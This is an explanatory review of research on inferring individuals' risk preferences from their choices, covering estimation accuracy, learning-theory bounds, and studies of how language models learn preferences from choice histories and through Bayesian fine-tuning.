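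Measuring D in money, as in the example of Ana and Ben, also solves the problem when one of the options is a sure amount. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014) prove in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* that certainty equivalents then always give the right ordering, because a sure amount is worth the same to everyone. When both options are risky, the reversal can still occur.

### Telling one theory from another

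All of these estimates take the theory of choice as given. Monroe's thesis also examines how many choices it takes to find out whether a person follows expected utility or rank-dependent utility. In rank-dependent utility, people give an outcome more or less weight than its probability, depending on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. For gambles with two outcomes, disappointment aversion is a special case of rank-dependent utility, so the task is similar to finding out whether a client's beta is zero.

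Harrison and Ng had given 80 pairs of gambles to 111 students. Monroe simulated people with known preferences similar to the students', had them make noisy choices from the same 80 pairs, and classified them with the procedure used for the students. Monroe repeated this with longer sets of questions, and used the estimates to calculate how much each simulated person gained from a series of insurance decisions. The gain from each decision is the certainty equivalent of the chosen option minus that of the alternative, and the sum of these gains is called the surplus.

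| Pairs of gambles per person | Expected utility people classified correctly | Rank-dependent people classified correctly | Average error in surplus, rank-dependent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 88% | 38% | -7.91 dollars |
| 400 | 95% | 75% | -1.96 dollars |
| 560 | 95% | 84% | -1.08 dollars |
| 1,040 | 95% | 93% | -0.31 dollars |

With 80 pairs, the procedure mistook most of the rank-dependent people for expected utility maximisers, and would have put about 60 out of 96 of them in the wrong group. Of the 96 real students Monroe could classify, 52 came out as expected utility maximisers, but this is little evidence that many of the students were.

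The errors matter because advice depends on the estimates. The true surplus of the rank-dependent people averaged about 28 dollars, so an error of 7.91 dollars is more than a quarter of it. For the expected utility people, the average error was only 99 cents on a surplus of about 15 dollars.

Monroe found that it was usually better not to classify people. Fitting the rank-dependent model to everyone, wherever the fit was usable, reduced the average error for rank-dependent people to $5.30 and increased it for expected utility people to $1.61. This lowers the overall average error unless more than about 81% of people follow expected utility. The rank-dependent model does little harm to expected utility maximisers because it includes their preferences as a special case. *The Welfare Consequences of Individual-level Risk Preference Estimation* (Monroe, 2023) examines further how weak classification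 affects judgements about welfare.

Some of the failure comes from the statistical test rather than the choices. Monroe (2020), in *The statistical power of individual-level risk preference estimation*, compared the 80 pairs with an older set of 100 by Hey and Orme, and concluded that people would have to make many more choices or researchers would have to redesign the questions. For one set of rank-dependent preferences, a test based on the estimated weights and their margins of error missed the rank dependence 90% of the time with the 80 pairs and 93% with the 100. In the paper's supplement, a test that compared how well the two theories fitted the same choices missed it 53% and 30% of the time. However, this second test often misclassified more than 10% of expected utility maximisers as rank-dependent, when the intended rate was 5%.

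People who are asked hundreds of questions get bored and tired, and if the questions are spread over several days, their circumstances may change. Monroe cites an experiment by Hey in which people answered 100 questions on each of five days. Some became more consistent with practice, but others did not, and a few became less consistent. *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences* reports that using other people's choices as well can greatly reduce the number an adviser needs from each person.

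### What learning theory guarantees

Simulations cover particular people and questions, while learning theory provides guarantees for a whole class of preferences at once. A common measure of how flexible such a class is is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of questions for which every possible pattern of answers fits some preference in the class. Answers to such a set can't contradict the theory that a person's preferences belong to the class.

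There are 1,024 ways to answer Holt and Laury's list of ten choices, but a person who follows expected utility and prefers more money can produce only ten of them, each with at most one switch. Any other pattern must contain a slip. In general, when the possible prizes are fixed, expected utility describes a person with one utility number per prize, and each choice places one linear constraint on those numbers. Because there are finitely many numbers, some patterns of answers become impossible once there are enough questions, so the VC dimension is finite.

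Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove that an observer can learn preferences from binary choices under fairly weak conditions. In the simplest case, where people never choose by mistake, any preferences that fit all the choices so far converge to the true ones as the number of choices grows. This requires that the questions eventually cover the whole range of options and that the class of preferences meets some technical conditions. An important condition is that near any two options a person considers equally good, there are two others that the person does not consider equally good.

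Their result for noisy choices is more relevant to an adviser. It estimates a person's preferences as those that contradict the fewest of their choices, which in the example of Ana and Ben amounts to the majority verdict. With randomly drawn questions, this estimate also converges on the person's true preferences. The adviser doesn't need to know how often people make mistakes or on which questions, as long as more than half the time they pick the option they prefer.

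When the VC dimension is finite, Chambers and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of choices needed. The limit grows with 1/r², where r is the smallest gap between how often the true preferences would match the person's choices and how often clearly wrong ones would. Halving r therefore quadruples the limit. Carla and Dan would make nearly the same choices, so r is tiny for them and the limit is enormous, even though mistaking one for the other would do very little harm.

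For expected utility, the upper limit on the number of choices needed can be written out. With three prizes and a fixed minimum advantage for the better option, it grows with the sixteenth power of the accuracy required, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 65,000. The limit holds for every possible person in the class, and the number needed may be far lower.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, study purchases at changing prices, which are closer to budget choices. They aim to predict what a person will buy next, which they note is harder than finding a utility function that fits past purchases. They cite a proof by Beigman and Vohra that no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions if the utility function is only assumed to increase with the amount of each good.

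With restrictions, it becomes possible. Zadimoghaddam and Roth begin with people for whom each unit of a good always adds the same utility. If such a person buys more of one good than another, the first must offer at least as much utility per dollar. Each purchase therefore narrows the range for the relative value of two goods, and a prediction can go wrong only if the new prices fall inside the remaining gap. For n goods and a permitted failure rate of delta, the number of purchases that is sure to be enough grows in proportion to

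(n²/delta) × ln(n²/delta)

With two goods and a failure rate of 10%, this comes to about 150 choices, ignoring any constant multiplier. A second result covers people who gain less and less utility from extra units of a good, provided that their total utility is the sum of the utilities of the goods. Expected utility in a budget choice has this form, because it is half the utility of one holding plus half the utility of the other. Disappointment aversion does not, because the weight on each holding depends on which is smaller. If the method divides each utility curve into ten steps, the corresponding number is about 50,000. Both results assume that people never make mistakes when choosing.

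The formulas give numbers of choices that are sufficient in the worst case, not necessary, and they ignore prior knowledge of which preferences are common, so they don't show that five choices are too few. They also give no guarantee for five choices. An estimator that would eventually find the right answer can still be badly wrong after five choices, and the guarantees for prediction apply only to new decisions drawn from the same source as the old ones. How much an adviser can infer from five choices depends on how much the adviser already knows. In the example, five choices were enough to classify 84% of clients correctly because the adviser knew in advance that each client was like either Ana or Ben, and how often each of them slips.

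## What language models recommend after 1, 5, 25 and 125 choices

Real people sometimes make choices that don't match their preferences, which makes it hard to tell whether a bad recommendation comes from the choice history or from the model's interpretation of it. One way to avoid this problem is to simulate customers who never make such mistakes. *Learning to Be Homo Economicus* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 this way. The 2026 version covers GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and is the main source on how recommendations change as the history grows.

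### Customers who never slip

Each simulated customer has a known rho and beta, taken from a grid of combinations of the two. A program picks random prices and uses the demand rule to calculate exactly what the customer would buy. The model receives 1, 5, 25 or 125 of these purchases before making its 25 recommendations. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently, Kim and colleagues repeated every combination of customer and history size 30 times.

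Without choice noise, two purchases that are neither corners nor equal splits are enough to calculate both parameters. With five random pairs of prices, Carla, whose rho is 0.45 and beta is 0.1, makes at least two such purchases more than 99.9% of the time. This is less likely for people who tend to put everything into one asset. Someone with a rho of 0.2 and a beta of -0.5 buys only the cheaper asset once the other costs about twice as much, so around one in nine of this person's five-choice histories would not be enough to determine both parameters. For most customers, though, a model that still gives poor advice after five choices has enough information but isn't using it well.

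### How the study scores advice

The simplest of the four measures is distance from the optimum. If we plot units of A against units of B, this is the distance between two points on the budget line, the recommended portfolio and the customer's best one, averaged over the new budgets. Distance doesn't show whether the advice was too bold or too cautious, so the researchers also record the share that goes into the cheaper asset. A share of 1 maximises the expected return, and a share below the customer's own means the advice is too cautious.

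The third measure is parameter recovery, which compares the rho and beta fitted to the 25 recommendations with the customer's true values. The fourth is welfare loss as a percentage of utility.

That percentage should be interpreted carefully because the utility formula has no natural zero. The table shows Ben's loss, calculated in four ways, when the assets' prices are 2.50 and 5 dollars and he follows advice to put everything into the cheaper one.

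| How the loss is calculated | Ben's loss |
|---|---|
| Utility, with payoffs in cents | 15% |
| Utility, with payoffs in dollars | 19% |
| Utility, with payoffs in tens of dollars | 72% |
| Certainty equivalents, in any unit | 25% |

Ben and the advice are the same in every row, but the percentage loss depends on an arbitrary scale. A utility loss of 19% for one customer therefore can't be compared with 10% for another who has a different rho. Comparing the same customer at two history sizes is safer. The researchers divide the loss after 125 choices by the loss after five, which largely removes the problem because the scale affects both numbers.

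### The starting point

By default, GPT-5 puts the whole budget into the cheaper asset, which is far from Carla's best portfolio. The distance, relative to the size of her best portfolio, averages about 0.6 over random prices. Buying equal amounts of each asset regardless of price would bring her closer, at about 0.4.

Other models make different recommendations when they have no history of a person's choices. GPT-4's recommendations without a history had an average rho of 0.645, which is within the ordinary human range, and an average beta of -0.045, which is slightly elation seeking. When the prompt told GPT-4 to act as a human decision maker instead of a recommendation system, its choices were slightly less risk averse, with a rho of 0.59 and a beta of -0.106.

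Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the default risk preferences of twelve models that answer without reasoning first, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model saw the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios and had to choose one by replying with a single letter. All twelve were risk averse. Buchanan and Foster scored each portfolio as its expected return minus a penalty multiplied by the average squared return, and the fitted penalty ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. At a penalty of about 0.0057, a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation scores the same as one with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, have a higher penalty and would lean towards the safer portfolio, while the other eight would lean towards the riskier one.

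These defaults partly depend on the format of the question. When both options were the same portfolio, most of the twelve models strongly favoured one of the two letters used to label them. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster corrected for the order of the options before estimating the penalties, but the recommendations that chatbot users see don't include that correction.

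GPT-5 seems to reach its default by calculation, and there is some evidence that calculating brings models closer to risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and when they saw all the sure amounts together. Both make it easier to calculate the average payoff and compare it with the alternatives. By GPT-5.6, the format hardly mattered, but Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average still varied by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time.

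A model that is risk-neutral in one test may be cautious in another. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered models gambles that were equally likely to pay half or one and a half times an average payoff, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the share of the average payoff each model would give up for certainty, and the value of rho that would explain it under expected utility.

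| Model | Given up at 10 dollars | Equivalent rho | Given up at 10 million dollars | Equivalent rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | none | 0 | 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 0.4 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 24% | 1.9 |

Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout. The researchers don't know why the larger models grow more cautious, but suggest that the models may have picked up the pattern from human writing, or that safety training makes them careful when a lot is at stake. Claude Sonnet 5 was neutral when the payoffs were plain tokens, so its caution in the table depends on the payoffs being dollars.

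Real money also makes more models cautious on a person's behalf. When each of the human's tokens was worth 10 dollars, seven of the eight models with usable results were more cautious than they had been with their own tokens, and the eighth, GPT-5.6, didn't change.

Some evidence suggests that a model's caution relative to other models carries over between tasks. Sun and colleagues had six models fly a drone in uncertain wind, assign priority to patients and choose investments. Five of the six kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. This is suggestive at best, because the order is consistent only when Grok 4 is left out, which leaves just five models.

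A short history therefore has to move a model away from a starting point that varies with the model and the wording of the question. Some choices do this much better than others. Someone who expected Carla to maximise her average payoff might see her lopsided purchase at prices of 2 and 6 dollars as a small deviation, but her much more even purchase at 4 and 5 dollars shows that she doesn't care only about the average.

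### One choice, then five

Kim and colleagues found that recommendations based on a single past choice can include dominated ones, which hold more of the expensive asset than of the cheap one. GPT-5's default recommendations do not have this flaw.

A model can end up recommending a dominated choice by copying the wrong feature of the example. When A costs 2 dollars and B costs 6, Carla spends about 76% of her money on A. Suppose A then costs 5 dollars and B costs 2.50. A model that concluded that she likes A, and kept the same split of the money, would recommend 15.1 units of A and 9.8 of B. Swapping the two quantities would give her the same chance of each payoff and save about 13 dollars. Carla actually likes to buy mostly the cheaper asset, plus some of the other for protection. Her one purchase fits both readings, but a model can reject the first without any history because it leads to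 a dominated choice.

After five choices, GPT-5's distance from the optimum is below 0.05 for a typical customer, so its recommendations are within about 5% of the best portfolio. This is a large improvement on the default, whose distance was roughly 0.6 in Carla's case.

GPT-5 could recommend portfolios close to the customer's optimum without having worked out why the customer buys what they buy. Dan, for example, has a beta of zero and a slightly higher rho than Carla. If an adviser mistook Carla for Dan and recommended his portfolios at every price, the average distance from her optimum would be only about 0.04, relative to the size of her best portfolio. A model could therefore score below 0.05 while missing her disappointment aversion completely. This would do Carla little harm on these budgets, but it would matter more if an adviser used the inferred parameters for other kinds of gambles,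 such as small bets, where she and Dan differ much more.

### From five choices to 125

GPT-5's advice to the typical customer does not visibly improve between 5 and 125 choices. The other results depend on the model and the customer.

GPT-5 learns rho better than beta, perhaps partly because random prices are rarely close enough to show beta clearly. But when purchases are noiseless, beta can also be calculated exactly from other prices, so GPT-5 isn't using all the available information.

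For some customers, GPT-5 recommends closer to equal amounts of both assets as the history grows. The model may be extending a disappointment-averse customer's equal splits to prices where they no longer apply. At prices of 2 and 6 dollars, an equal split would lower the certainty equivalent by about 12% for someone with a rho of 0.45 and a beta of 0.5, and by 27% for Ben, who has the same rho but a beta of zero. This failure differs from sticking to the default, because the model has moved too far away from maximising returns.

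Gemini 2.5 improves with more choices mainly for customers with a high beta. Claude Opus 4.1 improves across most of the grid, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it learns preferences from choices considerably better than GPT-5 does.

That conclusion is based on a ratio, the error after 125 choices divided by the error after five. A low ratio means that the extra choices helped, but a ratio near 1 is ambiguous. A model with an error of 0.04 after both five and 125 choices learned nearly everything from the first five, and a model with an error of 0.40 both times never learned, but both have a ratio of 1. A model whose error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 has a ratio of 0.5 and looks like a better learner than the model that stayed at 0.04, although its advice after 125 choices is still five times as far off as the other model's was after five.

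GPT-5's flat result for the typical customer is a success, since its distance was already below 0.05. The drift to equal splits is a failure regardless of the ratio. Claude's broad improvement shows that it uses a longer history, but a model can also improve broadly because it starts with large errors. Ranking the two models as advisers would require comparing their error levels for the same customers, with the number of past choices an adviser is likely to have.

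The comparison with standard machine-learning methods has the same difficulty. The researchers gave the same histories to three of them:

- Nearest neighbours looks up the past prices most similar to the new ones and copies what the customer did.
- A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts past choices by whether a price was above or below some threshold.
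- Support vector regression fits a smooth function to the past choices and ignores errors smaller than a set size.

All three methods improve almost everywhere on the grid as the history goes from five choices to 125, as we would expect of methods that start with no information about how people choose. With five examples, nearest neighbours often has to copy a purchase made at quite different prices, but with 125 the closest past pair of prices is typically about five times closer. These gains are therefore little evidence of whether the methods beat a language model after five choices, when an adviser would most need the help. They do show that the long histories contained usable information about the customers for whom GPT-5 failed to improve.

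One reason to be cautious about the differences between individual customers is that each history is a single random draw. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling their results many times to see how much the average varies. They resampled 30 repetitions that all used the same history, so the intervals reflect how much the model's answers vary, but not the effect of which prices that history happened to contain. This effect matters a good deal when h is 1 or 5, since one customer may have bought at informative prices and the next may not. With 125 purchases, most histories will be similar.

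The prompt also asks for the recommendations without any comment, so the model has to do the whole inference internally or in reasoning that the user doesn't see. Writing out the working helps with tasks like fitting a demand rule to a table of numbers. The results show what these models do with a plain request, and may understate what they could do if the prompt invited them to calculate.

### What GPT-4 learned in 2024

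In the earlier version, Kim and colleagues used parameters estimated from a later and larger experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which 1,182 participants each made 25 budget choices. They kept the 323 people whose rho and beta were both in the middle half of the estimates, picked 100 of them at random, and simulated up to 175 noiseless choices for each. They gave GPT-4 the first 1, 10, 25, 75 or 175 of these choices.

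To measure learning, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the parameter recovered from GPT-4's advice, rho, to the customer's true rho. A slope of 1 means that when one customer's true rho is 0.1 higher than another's, the rho recovered from the advice is also 0.1 higher. A slope of zero means the advice doesn't depend on the customer.

| Choices shown | Slope for rho | Slope for beta | Average rho behind the advice |
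|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.727 |
| 25 | 0.375 | 0.069 | 0.761 |
| 75 | 0.418 | 0.044 | 0.763 |
| 175 | 0.468 | 0.122 | 0.734 |

After one choice, GPT-4 gave everybody much the same advice, with a median rho of 0.693, barely changed from 0.690 with no history. Most of the learning about rho came with the first ten choices. By contrast, the slope for beta never rose much above 0.1 and never differed significantly from the slope after a single choice.

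Even after 175 choices, GPT-4's advice reflected less than half of the difference in rho between customers. For example, two customers with rhos of 0.45 and 0.85 would get advice suited to rhos of 0.67 and 0.86. That advice would suit the more cautious customer but be much too safe for the bolder one.

The fitted lines imply that the customers' true rho averaged about 0.59. Compared with that average, the last column shows that GPT-4's advice was too cautious after one choice and even more so after 175, an error that the slopes don't measure. GPT-4 also became better at ranking customers by caution. The paper's summary statistics suggest that these two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving the typical error in rho a little under 0.2 both after one choice and after 175. The longer history would therefore have helped an adviser rank clients by caution, but it would have helped very little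 in picking the right portfolio for each client.

Once the older GPT-3.5 had seen ten choices, its slopes for rho were about 0.5 to 0.6, higher than GPT-4's. But its estimates were much less precise, its slopes for beta jumped between negative and positive values, and its recommendations contradicted one another more often. The researchers judged GPT-4 better and more stable.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 the participants' actual choices, which include slips and odd habits that the simulations leave out. For the 323 people in the middle group, the slope for rho was 0.185, about half the slope with 25 simulated choices. The slope for beta was indistinguishable from zero. This test is less clean than the simulated one because nobody knows a real person's true rho. The researchers had to compare the advice with estimates fitted to the same 25 choices. Still, the test suggests that results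 from noiseless histories overstate how well the advice would fit real clients.

For all 1,182 participants together, the slope for rho was only 0.003. This result is not as bad as it looks, because one participant in twenty had a fitted rho above 23, which describes someone who buys nearly equal amounts at any price. GPT-4's recommendations mostly stayed between 0.3 and 0.85, so a line fitted through such extreme values was almost bound to be flat.

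One participant mistakenly chose a dominated option in eight of 25 choices. After seeing these choices, GPT-4 recommended a dominated option four times out of 25. Kim and colleagues read this as a sign that the model continues the pattern in the history rather than correcting it. A good human adviser would probably assume that the client had misread the question.

### Real people and later models

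The closest test with later models uses binary choices instead of budgets. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked American adults to choose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then from each of 13 new but similar pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the second set of choices from the first. It used extended thinking and was prompted to reason through each pair, whereas the budget experiment discouraged such reasoning. The analysis covers 267 people.

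The model predicted 65% of the new choices correctly with no information about the person, and 74% with all 13 earlier choices. That is a little over one more correct prediction in every 13.

Most of that gain came from the first few choices. With two choices from the harder questions, the model reached about 71%, as high as it did with the person's own written description of their preferences. Two choices from easy questions, in which one gamble was plainly better or paid far more on average, raised the figure only to 68%, probably because nearly everyone answers such questions the same way. Further choices of each kind helped less and less.

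The researchers also fitted a rho to each person's 13 choices, assuming expected utility and logit noise, and used it to predict the new choices. This standard method was right 75% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the language model's 74%. A model that allows for distorted probabilities did about as well. So Claude Opus 4.5 used these histories about as efficiently as an economist's estimator. That was not true of GPT-4 in 2024, or of GPT-5 for every customer on the grid.

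Inconsistency in people's choices seems to limit the accuracy here. If people pick their preferred option only about 85 to 92% of the time, as the experiments with repeated questions suggest, even an adviser who knew their preferences perfectly could not be more accurate than that. A longer history of choices, or a better theory of how people choose, might close the gap between 74% and this limit.

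The model got 99% of the easy questions right, but only about 70% of the rest. It was also less accurate for people whose choices showed the reversals of the Allais paradox. The first set of questions could reveal up to four reversals, and the model's accuracy was about 2.6 percentage points lower for each one a person showed. A quarter of the participants showed none, and nearly a quarter showed three or four. The simulated customers all follow the disappointment-aversion formula exactly, so they leave out people who depart from expected utility in other ways.

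When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, so Claude is not the only model that can predict well from a few choices. The two experiments measure different things, however, because a match rate counts every wrong prediction equally. If a client was almost indifferent between two gambles, predicting the wrong one does them very little harm. A model's advice could therefore be better or worse than a match rate of 74% would indicate.

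## Whether models keep learning as choices arrive one at a time

In the budget experiments, the model received a customer's whole history in one prompt. A real adviser is more likely to see one choice, recommend something, find out what the client wanted, and try again. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get better over such a sequence, using flights instead of gambles.

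### The flight task

The model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. It then learns which flight the user chose. After every round, the model also picks a flight for the same user from each of 100 new sets of three, without being told the answers. The score is its accuracy on these new sets, where guessing would get 33%.

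Each user has a weight of -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the four features. A negative weight on price means that the user likes cheap flights, and a positive one expensive flights. There are 625 combinations of weights, or 624 without the one where every weight is 0. To choose a flight, the user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and always chooses the flight with the highest total.

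The weights in this task describe how much someone cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. They don't measure risk attitudes, because the user knows exactly what each flight offers. But the inference has the same form as inferring risk attitudes: a few hidden numbers determine all of a person's choices, as rho and beta do in the budget task, and the assistant has to work backwards to them. The task is also small enough for a computer to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so we can separate a model's mistakes from the errors that any assistant would make with so little information.

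### How the Bayesian assistant updates

Qiu and colleagues compared the language models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have taken a different flight and divides the probability equally among those who remain. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest with those averages.

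As a smaller example, suppose flights differ only in price and duration, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight is -1, 0 or 1. Excluding the user who is indifferent to both leaves eight possible users, each with a probability of 12.5%. The actual user only wants a low price, so their weights are -1 on price and 0 on duration.

| Round | Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
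| 1 | B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | C | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | D | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | E | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | F | 1.0 | 0.4 |

In the first round, the user takes flight A, which is cheap and slow. Three other kinds of user would also have taken it. All three like long flights, but one likes low prices, one likes high prices and one doesn't care about price. The assistant rules out the other four kinds, and the probability of each remaining one rises to 25%. Their average weights are -0.25 on price and 0.75 on duration, so in the second round the assistant recommends flight E, the longest. Three of the four remaining kinds of user would want it. The actual user takes flight D, which nobody else on the list would have taken, so the assistant can now identify both weights.

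Flight E was the wrong recommendation, but it was the best guess the assistant could make at that point. The recommendation looks odd because hardly anyone likes long flights for their own sake. The assistant uses a prior in which every combination of weights is equally common, which is true of these simulated users.

With the full set of 624 users, the Bayesian assistant is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because five choices, each among three flights, have only 243 possible outcomes, too few to tell all 624 users apart.

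### What the language models did

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Qiu and colleagues say that performance often levels off after a single interaction, which describes the small models well. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37% after both one round and five, only four points better than guessing. Some of the larger models did learn from later rounds, though far less than they could have. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than half of what the Bayesian assistant gained, and Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained six or seven.

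Gemma's flat score is also a much worse result than GPT-5's flat score on budget choices, because GPT-5 had already learned most of what the task required, while Gemma had learned almost nothing.

The 720 human participants each advised one of 48 simulated users. They improved by eight points, but when they had little evidence, they often relied on simple rules such as recommending the cheapest flight. One simulated user cared mostly about leaving early and not at all about price. When this user wanted a $370 flight at 6 a.m., 60% of the participants recommended a $280 flight at 10 p.m.

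### Fixes that did not help

The researchers tried several ways of getting more out of Gemma 2 9B. None of them changed its recommendations much:

- Asking it to think step by step gave 39%.
- Continuing for 30 rounds instead of five gave 37%.
- Replacing clock times and dollar prices with plain numbers gave 36%.
- Showing it only correct past recommendations, so that its own mistakes weren't in the conversation, also gave 36%.

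Another test helps explain why. The researchers described the user's likely preferences to Gemma in words, using the Bayesian assistant's estimates. Gemma no longer had to infer the preferences, but it still picked the right flight only 38% of the time. It couldn't reliably combine four preferences with the details of three flights.

Gemma had picked up a little about the users. When the researchers asked it to rate a user's preferences from 1 to 5, and had a program calculate the best flight from its ratings, accuracy was 48%. With the Bayesian assistant's estimates in the prompt, the same procedure gave 62%. So Gemma was bad at both inferring preferences and acting on them, and a test that scores only recommendations can't separate the two problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 51% to 57% when a program calculated the best flight, but the human participants did not improve.

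The uniform mix of simulated users also makes the untrained models look worse than they would with ordinary travellers, because half the users who care about price want to pay more and half of those who care about duration want a longer flight. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to act as users, and most of them preferred cheap flights. The untrained models did well with these people from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. In a separate test on simulated users whose weights matched those the participants had reported, Gemma scored about 60%.

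A model that assumes everyone is typical can therefore look well personalised, because most people are fairly typical, and its mistakes mainly affect those who aren't. Gemma's accuracy dropped as a user's weights moved further from its initial assumptions, while the Bayesian assistant's accuracy hardly changed. An adviser like Gemma could serve Ben and many people like him for years without anyone noticing that it would never learn what Ana wants.

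### Training on guesses instead of answers

Qiu and colleagues then tried to teach the skill through fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples. They used three small open models and 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated user, and compared two teaching methods. In oracle teaching, the assistant always recommends the flight the user goes on to choose. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends the flight the Bayesian assistant would have picked, which is often wrong in the early rounds.

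| Model | Training | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | 48% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 43% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 55% | 68% |

Both kinds of training helped a lot, but all three models improved more when trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses than on the correct answers. Gemma trained on the guesses was within a point of the Bayesian assistant after one round, but five points behind after five rounds.

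Bayesian answers make better lessons than correct ones, even though some are wrong, probably because the model can work them out from what it has seen. In the small example, training on correct answers would teach the model to recommend flight D in the second round, even though the evidence so far pointed to E. Bayesian training would teach it to recommend E. Over many users, the correct answers would teach the same thing, since three of the four remaining users want E, but the model would have to find that pattern among the exceptions. This may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers also tried fine-tuning on more examples and saw no significant improvement.

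The researchers tested two other explanations for why Gemma learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from correct answers. The first is that any wrong answers would help, by discouraging the model from memorising the examples. To test this, they trained Gemma on correct answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian assistant's error rate. Gemma reached only 45%. The second is that the guesses passed on the right prior, in which every user is equally likely. To test this, they gave the Bayesian assistant a badly wrong prior, the opposite of Gemma's own prior, and trained Gemma on the resulting guesses. Gemma still reached 66%, compared with 61% from correct answers, so the right prior accounts for some of the benefit but not most of it.

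The Bayesian-taught Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian assistant it had learned from when simulated users picked something other than their best flight between 10% and 60% of the time. The assistant rules out any preference weights that would not have led to the observed choice, so a single mistake can eliminate the user's true weights. The assistant could also be built to allow for mistakes, as the logit rule does, so this result doesn't show that a language model handles choice noise better than a well-designed estimator.

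### Hotels and shopping

The models were fine-tuned only on flights. Qiu and colleagues also tested them on hotels, which differed in price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre, and on a shopping task with real products. Each shopper had a few goals, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL, and the model had to infer them from the shopper's choices. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after five rounds.

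| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on correct answers for flights | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses for flights | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Trained on shopping | – | – | 84% |

The benefit carried over to hotels and shopping, with some loss. On hotels, the Bayesian-taught Gemma was 15 points behind the Bayesian assistant, compared with five on flights. On shopping, it was 11 points behind a version trained on the shopping task itself. The shopping result may be more useful in practice, because shoppers might want too many different things for anyone to easily write a Bayesian assistant for that task.

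In the shopping task, the untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 46% after one round to 54% after five, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 50% to 59%. The plateau in the flight task therefore doesn't reflect a general inability to learn from choices. A shopping goal like "machine washable" appears in words in the product descriptions, whereas a model can infer how much someone cares about flight duration only by comparing numbers across several flights. Inferring preferences from budget choices is more like the flight task.

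In all three tasks, the model chooses from a short list and is told after each round what the user wanted. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the method would help larger models or models trained to reason in words, and whether it would work for choices along a continuous scale. A budget choice is continuous, and its formula is more complicated than a weighted sum. Success with hotels is therefore only modest evidence that the same training would help a model learn rho and beta.

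### What changes inside the model

A fine-tuned model could give Bayesian-looking answers without representing anything about the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three versions of Gemma 2 9B in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. One version had no fine-tuning, one was fine-tuned on correct answers, and one was fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant's guesses. They first measured how often each version made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant. The version trained on the assistant's guesses did so 84% of the time, the version trained on correct answers 69%, and the version without fine-tuning not much more often than chance.

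Even the Bayesian-taught model's mistakes were fairly sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. But it was overconfident, with an average probability of 74% on the flight it recommended, while the assistant put only 46% on its own choice. The researchers had to sharpen the assistant's probabilities considerably before the two sets matched well.

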